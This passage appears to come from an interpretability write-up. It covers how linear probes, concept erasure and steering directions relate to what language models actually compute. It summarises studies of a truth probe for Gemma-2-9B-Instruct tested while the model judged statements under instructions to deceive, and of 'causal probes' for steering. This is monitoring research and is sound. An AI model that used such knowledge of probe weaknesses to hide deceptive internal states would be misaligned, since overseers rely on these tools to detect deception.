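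The method often removed most of the 128 dimensions in a layer, and a set that large can contain information other than the target. In 12 of 16 cases with the larger pretrained models, it reached its limit of 256 removed directions before probes fell to chance. The target in these tasks is also the answer the networks were trained to give, so it would be surprising if they did not need it. An error signal is usually not the model's output, so erasing it could have a much smaller effect.

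In the example with two copies, projecting out the mean difference would also have solved the problem, because the mean difference is proportional to (1, 1) and removing it removes both copies at once. With real data the mean difference is only an estimate, so some of the signal can remain. For example, when Liu computed three directions from one half of the data and removed them from the other half, accuracy at classifying the type of failure fell by only 0.2 points. Projecting out the overthinking direction may therefore have left much of the signal in place. Refitting a probe on new questions after the projection would show how much remains.

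### The parts of a direction that affect the output

A probe's direction can combine components that the model uses with others that merely correlate with the label. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to separate the two in a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly a small change in the feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

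They then removed groups of features while the model judged factual statements under instructions to deceive. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the interventions did not simply break it.

| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) |
| High only on the probe's list | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The first result follows partly from the selection method, because the researchers chose those features for their influence on the answer. The gap was also narrower on held-out statements, at 12.2% compared with 8.5%. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Among 800 statements, removing 16 features from both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model did not become more accurate. The features seem to support the answer "True", whether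 or not it is correct.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the same push can work in one context and fail in another. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of words associated with it. For a small push v, the change in this probability is approximately

sd(Jv) × sd(r) × corr(r, Jv).

The matrix J converts a small push to the hidden state into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for the others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push affects the output. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. The third, alignment, depends on whether the push favours those tokens over others.

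If the words that start a correction have a total probability *q*, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.5 when q is one half but about 0.1 when q is 1%. Steering that easily produces "Wait" at the end of a sentence may therefore do little in the middle of one. In tests with 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. A null result at one token may therefore be due to the context rather than the direction.

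Shafran and Geva also trained "causal probes", whose weights could use only the 128 directions with the largest effect on the model's output. The median improvement in steering, scored by both concept expression and fluency, ranged from 17% for Llama-3.1-8B to 118% for Gemma-2-9B. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes thus put some of their weight on directions that help with classification but hardly affect what the model writes. The causal probes often steered only about as well as plain mean differences.

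Applying this method to errors would require choosing words to represent the concept. Shafran and Geva's concepts, such as geographic locations, have characteristic vocabularies. For errors, the obvious candidates are words that begin corrections, like "Wait" and "Actually". A causal probe based on these words might detect that a correction is about to begin but miss errors that the model does not correct.
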